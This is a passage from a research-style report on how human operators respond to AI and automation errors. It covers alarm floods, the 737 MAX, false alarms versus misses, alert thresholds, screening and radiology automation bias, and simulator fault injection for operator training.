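Startle had a small effect compared with having a difficult task. Moving from the bottom to the top of the startle scale would add about 196 milliseconds, while the engine failure, which the pilots had to counteract by hand, added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal takeoff after accounting for startle. The engine failure also lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The lightning strike was among the most startling events, but it required no action and its effects passed quickly. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that startle could impair information processing for 17 to 60 seconds.

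These results don't really contradict Landman's. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to need much reframing, and a pilot whose display goes blank has an obvious backup to look at. The experiments also measured different things, and someone can respond promptly to spoken numbers while being quite wrong about what the aircraft is doing. In the stall experiment, the unexpected stall raised startle and workload as well as surprise, so surprise may not fully explain the result. The startle result is also uncertain because the pilots gave their ratings after the event, and those who had struggled may have remembered being more startled.

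For a rare AI error, the stall and banking experiments seem the better guide, because the operator mainly has to work out that an accepted explanation is wrong. But neither experiment involved an AI, and a pilot has only seconds to respond to a stall, while an operator in a process plant may have minutes or hours.

### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The industrial alarm standard ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Floods put pressure on operators by adding to their workload, leaving less time for each alarm and making a lot of noise.

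The alarms in a flood can all be correct. When one piece of equipment fails, pressures, levels and temperatures elsewhere in the plant drift past their limits, and each sets off its own alarm. Most of these alarms don't help the operator find the cause. So the share of alerts that are real, which is a good measure of a detector in routine work, is a poor guide to how useful its alerts will be in a flood.

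The standard example is the 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, summarized in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. On the morning of Sunday, July 24, an electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying the rest. Staff kept the catalytic cracker running after the other units in its complex had shut down. A faulty valve then closed the outlet of a vessel while hydrocarbon liquid was still flowing in, but the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The last fires went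 out on Tuesday evening.

According to HSE's later guidance on alarm handling, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator faced about 12 times the ISA example rate. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the relevant display and decide whether it mattered, the pair could have dealt with 44 of the 275.

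HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but this was only one of several causes. The control displays gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The liquid must have been building up well before the final flood of alarms, so the operators had longer than 11 minutes to find the blocked outlet, but their screens showed the valve as open.

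Milford Haven had no AI monitoring system, and it isn't obvious that one would have helped. A system that compared flow in with flow out might have detected the accumulating liquid. One that relied on the valve's reported position could have repeated the operators' wrong explanation, or added another alarm to the other 275.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

A single fault can also set off alarms that point toward different problems. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, which had no learned component, moved the stabilizer (the horizontal surface at the tail) to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

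Boeing had expected pilots to treat unwanted stabilizer movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a known fault with a known procedure. They would switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and, if necessary, turn it by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this expectation in a simulator by producing only the stabilizer movement, without the bad sensor reading or its other effects. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

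In terms of Landman's model, the crews had evidence for several frames at once. A stick shaker suggests that the aircraft is close to stalling, and pilots usually respond to that by lowering the nose, but these aircraft were in danger because the nose was already going down. The airspeed alert suggests faulty instruments and has its own checklist. A pilot in Boeing's test only had to recognize a runaway stabilizer, which is much easier.

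The alarms alone do not explain the accidents. The day before the first crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, turned off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. A third pilot in the cockpit may have given them some spare attention. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first accident, so the crew who crashed had little chance of recognizing it. The crew in the second accident did switch off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabilizer by hand, and they later restored the power. Still, anyone testing an operator's response to an AI error could easily leave out the other alarms, as Boeing did, by showing only a wrong diagnosis on the screen. If a bad sensor misleads the AI, the same sensor will probably trigger other alarms as well.

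### Help for the operator in a simulated control room

Better alarm handling and AI advice are supposed to relieve this kind of pressure. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared them in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants in four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms prioritized so that critical ones stood out. The third had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI that gave advice.

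Participants handled three faults. The first two, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, produced few alarms. In the third, the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field worker supposedly fixed the cooling.

Prioritizing alarms made little difference in the first two scenarios, but in the flood, participants with prioritized alarms made significantly fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. Both groups had about the same number of alarms, so the benefit probably came from knowing which ones mattered. But Amazu and colleagues also report that the group without prioritization adjusted the cooling more accurately. Moving procedures from paper to screen sped up responses in the easiest scenario but had no clear effect on the outcome of the flood.

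Seven of the eight researchers also co-wrote an earlier paper on AI advice in a simulated control room, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). It describes a system that combines a model of how plant conditions and decisions affect one another with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work. The researchers found that the system could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. They also found a trade-off with situation awareness, which may fall as operators depend too much on the system's guidance.

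This fits the lumberjack claim, and here the aid is an AI. But all three faults in the 92-person experiment were in the plant, as in the nuclear experiment. Measuring how much reduced situation awareness harms performance would require an experiment in which the AI recommends the wrong action during the flood, with a comparison group that gets no advice.

The results also may not fully apply to working operators. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. An experienced operator might need the help less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less after an event (a correlation of about −0.6). But Landman notes that long experience of normal situations might make frames more rigid, and studies of expertise in unfamiliar situations have had mixed results. The students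 also had less reason to be complacent than an operator who had received years of good advice from the AI, and they knew that no real reactor would overheat.

The statistics are also a reason for some caution. Amazu and colleagues analyzed data from 87 people in groups of 21 to 23. Their table comparing the groups with and without prioritized alarms has 31 statistical tests, and one or two would be expected to come out significant by chance. Seven did, five of them in the flood scenario, so prioritization very likely had an effect there. The lower error rate is among the weaker of the seven results (p = 0.034), and a replication with professional crews would be useful.

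### A false report in 2026

An incident from the US military's war with Iran suggests what can happen when AI output is wrong and people are in a hurry. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a report circulated in the spring had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked into the report and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China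 ship* (2026). The analyst's position was similar to an operator's, although the chatbot was not a monitoring system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. It is also unclear from the public accounts what the analyst asked the chatbot, whether they checked its answer against anything else, and how much time they had to do so.

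## How false alarms and misses change operators differently

Meyer claims that false alarms and misses in warning systems have separate effects on operators. False alarms erode compliance, which is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds. An operator who has found nothing wrong after 50 alerts is likely to take the next one less seriously. Misses erode reliance, which is the tendency to assume all is well when there is no alarm. An operator who once found a tank overflowing while the screen showed no alarm is likely to trust a quiet screen less.

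False alarms reduce the share of alerts that are real, so a sensible operator would be less willing to act on an alert. Misses reduce the share of silences that are correct, known as the negative predictive value, so the operator would be less willing to leave the process alone during a silence. If a system raised many false alarms but never missed anything, a sensible operator would be wary of its alerts and keep trusting its silences.

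### Testing the claim

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students with a simulated alarm. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

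Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the ball less well than those with the perfect alarm, because they were watching the gauge. When their alarm did sound, they reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm. They also caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but their alarm missed four failures in five.

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a real alarm, while students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group also tracked less accurately, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only before any alarm or failure, when a student whose alarm never missed anything had no need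 to look at the gauge. They concluded that false alarms do more harm overall because they reduce reliance as well as compliance.

That conclusion is plausible, but with eight students in each group, the difference in tracking between the false-alarm and miss-prone groups could be due to chance. The false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so those students may instead have glanced at the gauge to prepare for the next one. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because preparation should have made the students faster.

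Later experiments have produced conflicting results on the extra effect. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Software showed a red cue when it detected a 3 and a green cue when it did not. Green cues were correct 90% of the time in both groups of students. The group whose red cues were 95% correct also relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were only 75% correct gave the green cues no detectable weight. Errors among the green cues did not affect compliance with the red ones.

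To explain this asymmetry, Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and so stop relying on a system when it gives no alarm if their trust in it falls for any reason. A common explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but this doesn't fit the experiment well because both cues were equally visible and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

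Two other studies did not find the asymmetry. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft with an alarm that was 90% or 60% reliable. Lower reliability reduced compliance only if the alarm was prone to false alarms, and reduced reliance only if it was prone to misses, as Meyer's claim implies. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to reproduce the asymmetry with simulated baggage. People responded faster to bags containing a target when their aid was prone to misses, but neither accuracy nor response times showed a general difference between the two kinds of error.

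Meyer's basic distinction has held up fairly well, but it is uncertain whether false alarms also affect reliance. Poor reliability can't fully explain that effect, because the 60% reliable alarm didn't produce it. None of these experiments tested conditions close to the running example, in which 99% of alerts are false and a miss comes once in ten years.

### The best threshold for a rare disaster

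Designers influence which errors operators meet by choosing the alert threshold. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, note that they usually favor catching more targets at the price of more false alarms. Signal detection theory shows when this makes sense. The same ratio β that sets a human searcher's best criterion also sets an AI's. If the scores with and without an event form two bell curves of equal width, the threshold follows from the logarithm of β:

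best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The threshold is in standard deviations above the average score for an uneventful check. The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. Rare events raise the threshold above the midpoint, and harmful misses lower it.

In the running example, p is 1 in 10,000 and d′ is 3.97. If a false alarm wastes $20 of the operator's time and a miss causes $10 million of damage, a miss is 500,000 times as costly. The logarithm is then −3.91, and the best threshold is 1.99 − 0.99 = 1.00. The table compares this result with those for two other cost ratios.

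| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Events caught | False alarms | Misses | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 37% | One in 6 years | 1.3 a year | 4 in 5 |
| 2,600 | 2.33 | 95% | 200 a year | One in 10 years | 1 in 106 |
| 500,000 | 1.00 | 99.85% | 3,200 a year | One in 340 years | 1 in 1,600 |

If false alarms and misses were equally bad, the AI should stay silent through most real events. The threshold in the running example is best if a miss does about $52,000 of damage. If a miss does $10 million of damage, the operator should accept 16 false alarms a shift. A designer who accepts thousands of false alarms may therefore be reasoning correctly about a rare disaster.

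But the formula assumes that the operator responds to every alert. Moving from the second row to the third raises the share of events that trigger an alert from 95% to 99.85%, and also produces sixteen times as many false alarms. Those false alarms could easily lead the operator to act on 5% fewer of the real alerts, which would cancel the gain.

### The cry-wolf effect and rational doubt

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance caused by many false alarms. In extreme cases, people ignore alerts altogether. This is not necessarily rational, even when nearly all alerts are false. In the second row of the table, an alert has a 1 in 106 chance of being real, and a miss is as bad as 2,600 false alarms. Ignoring the alert is therefore about 25 times as bad, on average, as checking it. If the designer has set the threshold by the formula, even the weakest alert is worth checking, though only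 just.

An operator may still have good reasons to respond less eagerly. They can check another instrument before shutting down a pump, or deal with a more urgent problem first. Responding may also have different consequences from the ones the designer had in mind. For example, a nurse who leaves one patient to check a false alarm on another loses time with the first patient, which the designer may have valued at a few dollars. Incentives can also keep operators from striking the right balance, because every false alarm interrupts them, while a miss mostly harms someone else.

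Comparing how people respond to real and false alarms can show whether they doubt the alarm or ignore it. Dixon and colleagues' students agreed with 93% of the real alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge and not just ignoring the spoken alarm. That is a reasonable response to an alarm that is wrong 44% of the time. Yet they were slower and less accurate than students who had no alarm, so the alarm hurt their performance even though they used it fairly sensibly.

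### Automated explosives detection

Airport screeners face the same problem with much higher stakes. In their 2022 experiment with bombs hidden in electronic devices, Huegli and colleagues also recorded how screeners responded to the simulated detector's alarms. The detector gave 12 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so about a quarter of its alarms were real.

| Share of images that screeners judged suspicious | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
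|---|---|---|
| Bomb, alarm | 58% | 46% |
| No bomb, alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Bomb, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| No bomb, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

Screeners rejected 42% of the correct alarms for trays and 54% of those for bags. By these figures, screener and detector together caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every alarmed item for a secondary search, which would have caught at least 75% of the bombs.

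They describe the rejected alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect. But the experiment can't show that false alarms caused the rejections, because every screener with a detector saw the same number of false alarms. Compliance also fell when the bombs were harder to see, though the number of false alarms was unchanged. The simpler explanation is that screeners rejected an alarm when they looked inside the red frame and saw nothing that resembled a bomb.

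The screeners relied too much on their own visual judgment. About one in seven of the alarmed trays they cleared contained a bomb, as did one in six of the alarmed bags they cleared. Nobody would knowingly accept that risk to save a minute's search. Alarms at real checkpoints are almost always false, so the screeners may have brought habits from work that suit a checkpoint better than this test.

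The 2025 experiment tested a different error, which the researchers call a miscue. The detector highlights a harmless object while a real threat lies elsewhere in the image, which resembles a wrong diagnosis of a real problem. The researchers analyzed results from 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images. The detector again caught 75% of the bombs and gave 32 incorrect alarms. One group saw all 32 on harmless bags, another saw all 32 on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame, and a third saw half of each.

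Bomb detection hardly differed between the three groups, with hit rates of 93%, 92% and 90%. Knife detection was about 8 percentage points worse with miscues. The mixed group was no better at finding knives than the group that saw only miscues, though it saw half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to treat an incorrect alarm as a sign to look elsewhere, whereas alarms in the mixed group gave no such clue.

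Screeners' hit rates for bombs were so high that, even if they had found every bomb the detector flagged, they must also have found at least 60% of those it missed. Screeners in the 2022 experiment found far fewer of the bombs their detector missed. Both detectors had the same hit rate, but the bombs in the later experiment were not inside electronic devices, so their wires and detonators were easier to recognize. The harm from a detector's miss seems to depend heavily on whether the operator could have detected the threat alone.

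An aid also helps people less if they are already skilled. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. The aid always raised an alarm when a gun or knife was present, but it also gave false alarms and miscues, and was right 75% of the time. It improved the students' detection but not the screeners'. The screeners still followed its advice more often than the students did, perhaps because they used it to confirm decisions they had already made.

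Explaining the errors may not be enough to prevent them. In Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), half of 120 students learned that the software could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. Those students took longer over each image than the others and were no better at finding weapons.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

People build up habits of compliance and reliance over many alerts and silences. A first failure is different because the operator has had no earlier errors to learn from. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied first failures with a decision aid in a simulated process-control task. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

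Correct advice had made diagnosis faster and more accurate and had reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both reversed these benefits, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as a sign of complacency. They attribute the larger effect of wrong advice to automation bias. They recommend that aids indicate when their confidence is low, which would help only if the AI's confidence falls when it is wrong.

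Misses by an AI monitoring system can still be harmful, because the operator may not know that there is anything to diagnose. When a decision aid stops giving advice, by contrast, its user can see that they have to diagnose the problem themselves.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice strongly affected professionals' judgments. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they partly reflect the help readers got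 from correct ones.

The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study that compared people's interpretations of radiographs before and after they saw the AI's output. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect, or by 9.6 points among students. Participants answered first without the AI, which may have protected them from its errors.

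### False positives and false negatives in radiology

*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, reports that readers performed worse when the AI failed to mark a cancer (a false negative). False alarms, or false positives, seem to have done less harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same study, says radiologists handled them well and maintained good specificity. It warns that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest when the AI marks nothing on an image.

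Eye tracking may help explain why. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on cancers that the AI had missed, only slightly fewer than the 0.47 they made without AI. Published accounts also differ on whether individual fixations became shorter with false negatives or with false positives, so the performance results are better evidence than the eye movements.

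These findings seem to conflict with Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms are worse. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. In the gauge experiment, false alarms slowed the students down and distracted them from a second task, and the students knew that the miss-prone alarm would miss most failures. A radiologist can usually examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no particular place to look when a cancer is unmarked. A false positive may do little harm to the current case and still reduce compliance later, which a short reading study is unlikely to detect.

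Other evidence also suggests that people correct false positives more readily than misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Overall, the radiologists corrected 193 of 394 false positives (49%) and 20 of 52 false negatives (38%), though this difference may be because the missed cancers were harder to see. They were about twice as likely to correct an AI's error as another radiologist's, and they corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI.

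Their skepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and it did not make up for the AI's extra false positives. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Reviewers rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses. An instructor who uses only obvious false alarms in a simulator could therefore overestimate an operator's judgment.

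False positives can also make inexperienced readers more likely to accept bad advice, the reverse of crying wolf. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Ten scans included a false positive. The three least experienced readers rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" at those locations 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21 with AI. The three most experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without AI.

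The AI still helped the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. But two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. For them, a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary scan even if it did not change their diagnosis.

The readers in Kim and colleagues' study overwhelmingly agreed that the AI's sensitivity mattered far more than its specificity. Many assumed that the manufacturer had designed it to favor sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Believing that the system favored false alarms over misses seems to have supported their reliance on it, which is consistent with Meyer's reasoning. Whether that reliance is safe depends on how often the AI misses aneurysms, which these readers could not learn because none of the 20 scans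 was chosen to include a miss.

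## How a simulator injects known faults

An instructor can use a simulator to produce errors that operators rarely meet at work. Engineers call this fault injection. The instructor causes a known error in the AI or its inputs at a chosen moment while recording the true state. That record is needed to judge afterward whether the operator was right.

*EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and similar systems in simulation, writes an injection as

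y′ = ω(y, θ)

where y is whatever the tester alters, ω is the kind of alteration, θ holds its settings, and y′ is the result. To fake a stuck flow meter, for example, y would be the meter's reading, ω would replace it with a constant, and θ would give the constant and perhaps the starting time. An instructor has to make each of these choices, and a poor one can teach the operator something false.

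### What counts as a failure of the AI

The dispute over the nuclear experiment was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as a failure of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that very narrow and very broad definitions make it hard to test predictions about operators. They proposed three categories of automation failure, with human and organizational slips in a separate group. An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation itself, such as a loss of power. A systemic failure arises from how equipment, logic and functions interact, as when software that works correctly receives bad data. A human-automation interaction breakdown is a mismatch between the design and the people using it, for example when the automation changes mode without showing it.

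Slides from the Norwegian research organization SINTEF (2024) give an example of a systemic failure for a nuclear simulator. The automation keeps working toward its goals without detecting that equipment has failed, masks the failure from the operator, and eventually has parts that work against each other. This failure would test the lumberjack claim better than a stuck valve would.

In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) sort failures into four classes by mechanism. In a basic failure, a sensor, data link, motor or power supply breaks. In a design-induced failure, everything works as programmed, but the designers did not foresee the situation. Their example is an airliner whose cockpit door opened automatically when the cabin lost pressure, as intended, and then blocked the lavatory door. In a coordination failure, the operator can't see or follow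 what the automation is doing. In a systemic failure, several automated functions interfere with one another or go wrong together.

The two schemes use some of the same words but often disagree. This is roughly how they would classify some faults of an AI that monitors a plant:

| Fault | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's server loses power | Elementary | Basic |
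| A stuck sensor makes the AI report a healthy plant | Systemic | Basic |
| The AI overlooks a kind of leak that its designers never considered | Systemic | Design-induced |
| The AI switches to a less sensitive mode without showing it | Interaction breakdown | Coordination |
| One bad sensor misleads the AI and sets off unrelated alarms | Systemic | Systemic |

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that sorting failures this way is useful and warns that labels steer blame. After an accident, investigators look at the technology if the label is "automation failure" and at the operator if it is "human performance challenges", while an organization that never tested for the situation may escape attention. Cases are also often hard to classify. If an operator doesn't understand the system, the cause may be poor training or an interface that is too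 confusing to learn from. Chiou would allow several labels for one case, and still thinks a list of failures could help people who test systems.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather focus on whether the display shows people what the automation is doing, since accidents also happen when the automation works as designed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects that studying one operator with one piece of automation leaves out too much, because failures arise from whole systems of people and machines.

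Whether operators respond differently to the different categories of fault matters more to an instructor, but there is little evidence on this. An operator who sees a calm screen while a tank fills up has much the same problem whether a sensor has stuck or the server has crashed. But an experiment that Cooke describes suggests that what people think has failed can matter. Teams of three flew a simulated drone to take photographs. One member was an actor posing as an AI, who sometimes failed to understand requests. At other times, part of the display stopped showing location information. The two real participants got around the display failures by passing each other the missing information. When the "AI" failed, they could only keep repeating the request, and many gave up and moved on without the photo. Some assumed the mistake was their own, because they thought the AI ought to know the task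 better than they did.

The most useful definition of failure for training is a broad one, in which the AI fails whenever its output or silence doesn't match the true state of the process, whatever the reason. Van Paassen and colleagues similarly observe that operators regard any loss of support as an automation failure, even if an engineer would blame the sensor. The instructor's notes should still include the cause, because it determines what else in the control room should be wrong at the same time.

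### Faults worth injecting

Misses, false alarms and wrong diagnoses are the obvious faults to inject, but operators should also experience other kinds of AI failure at least once. The table uses the earlier example of falling flow, where a pump bearing has failed but the AI diagnoses a stuck valve.

| Fault | What the operator sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | No alert, though flow is falling | The flow gauge |
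| False alarm | An alert, though flow is normal | The flow gauge |
| Late alert | A correct alert, too late for the easy remedy | The gauge's trend before the alert |
| Wrong diagnosis | A correct alert that blames the valve | Opening the bypass doesn't help |
| Drift | More and more errors after the plant changes | A log comparing alerts with what really happened |
| Silent outage | A normal screen, though the software has stopped | The time of the last update, if the screen shows it |
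| Misplaced confidence | "Stuck valve, 97%" on thin evidence | A record of how often such figures were right |
| Plausible but false explanation | "Stuck valve, because pressure rose upstream", when it didn't | The upstream pressure gauge |

A late alert can only be defined relative to a deadline. Suppose a tank overflows ten minutes after a valve sticks, and the operator needs four minutes to close another valve by hand. An alert after five minutes leaves the operator one minute to think. An alert after seven minutes is no better than no alert, because the operator can't close the valve in time, and an instructor who records it as a late alert will wrongly conclude that the operator was slow.

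Drift is the hardest fault to fit into a training session. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analyzed 150 incidents in software that combines several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every automatic health check. These failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true gap is probably wider, because unnoticed faults don't get reported. Most of these systems were not monitoring systems, but a detector that has slowly gone out of date could also give wrong output while passing its health checks. An instructor with an hour has to either speed up the drift, which makes it easier to notice, or start the session with the AI already degraded.

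Misplaced confidence and false explanations usually accompany another fault. To measure how much harm they do, an instructor can show some operators a wrong diagnosis with 97% confidence and others the same diagnosis with 55%. It also helps to check whether operators read the explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians in a simulation paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

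### Five ways to produce a fault

The methods differ in how realistic the AI's error is and in how they affect the operator's independent cues, meaning information that doesn't come from the AI. Whether anyone could catch the error depends on these cues. If every gauge matches the AI's wrong output, a trainee who trusts the AI has done nothing wrong.

The simplest method is to script the output. The instructor writes the AI's message in advance and the simulator displays it at the right moment, so every operator meets the same error and the true state is known. The trauma-care and intensive-care experiments described below both used this method. The gauges stay accurate unless the instructor changes them too. One weakness is that the instructor may write errors that no real AI would make and give them arbitrary confidence figures. A script also can't adapt to what happens during the exercise.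 If the operator opens the bypass early and flow recovers, a scripted warning about falling flow will make no sense.

A simulator can run the real AI and inject faults by shifting its alert threshold. Raising the threshold produces misses and late alerts, and lowering it produces false alarms. These errors occur in cases near the cutoff, as many real ones do, and the gauges still show correct readings. If an AI's anomaly score is climbing by half a standard deviation a minute, raising the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations delays the alert by three minutes.

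But the threshold affects everything else in the session. In the running example, an instructor who wanted the AI to miss half of all events would have to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.97. That would also cut false alarms from 200 a year to fewer than one, so operators would practice with an AI that raises far fewer alarms than the one they use at work. The instructor can avoid this by shifting the threshold only while an event is under way. Shifting the threshold also can't produce a wrong diagnosis, or a miss in which an obvious but unfamiliar event gets a low score.

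To simulate corrupted sensor input, the instructor feeds the AI a false reading and lets it draw its own wrong conclusion. The operator's task depends heavily on where the false reading enters. If the instructor alters only the AI's copy of the data, the operator can spot the error by glancing at the gauge, which is still correct. If the simulated sensor itself fails, the gauge is wrong too, along with every other display and alarm that uses the sensor. In the 737 MAX accidents, for instance, the faulty sensor also distorted the captain's altitude and airspeed readings, according to van Paassen and colleagues. An operator facing a fault like this has to find accurate information elsewhere, perhaps by comparing flow in with flow out or phoning someone near the tank. Both faults can happen in reality, but the first is far easier to detect, and results from one are a poor guide to the other.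 The instructor should also test the fault beforehand, since the AI may ignore the bad reading or correctly report a broken sensor.

An instructor can also replay a real failure from a recording of the AI's inputs and outputs. The error is realistic because it actually happened, and any other cues that were recorded are as accurate or misleading as they were at the time. Replay works well for X-ray images, which stay the same whatever the operator does, but badly for a process that the operator controls, because a recorded drop in flow, for example, will continue even if the operator acts to correct it. Instructors can also replay only the failures that somebody noticed, which leaves out the best-hidden ones. And the AI may no longer make the same mistake after the supplier updates it.

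A simulator can also run the real AI on hard cases and wait for it to make mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, listened and suggested diagnoses, and it was wrong in 51. In the other 120, the assistant ran but the doctors never saw its suggestions.

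The hidden suggestions show how often doctors make the AI's mistakes on their own. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, after statistical adjustment, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, but even if it is real, most of the agreement with the AI's errors would have happened anyway. One complication in copying this design is that the AI's errors and the doctor's were not independent. The AI's only input was the conversation, so if a doctor asked the wrong questions, both lacked the information needed for a correct diagnosis. The same may be true of real consultations.

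The last method is to degrade the model deliberately. For instance, engineers could retrain the plant's AI without any examples of bearing failures. It would then misdiagnose a bearing failure as something else, probably with a confidence figure and an explanation, while the gauges still read correctly. Paul and Nandy did something similar in a test system when they silently replaced the component that converts text into numbers for searching. They ran 100 trials for each of 23 kinds of fault, with no operator involved. Degrading the model is the most natural way to produce drift, but the instructor can't control exactly when the model will err, and it may develop other, unintended faults.

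| Method | Faults it suits | The operator's independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted output | Any, especially wrong diagnoses and false explanations | Truthful |
| Shifted threshold | Misses, late alerts, false alarms | Truthful |
| Corrupted sensor input | Misses, false alarms, wrong diagnoses | Truthful if only the AI's copy is false, otherwise partly false |
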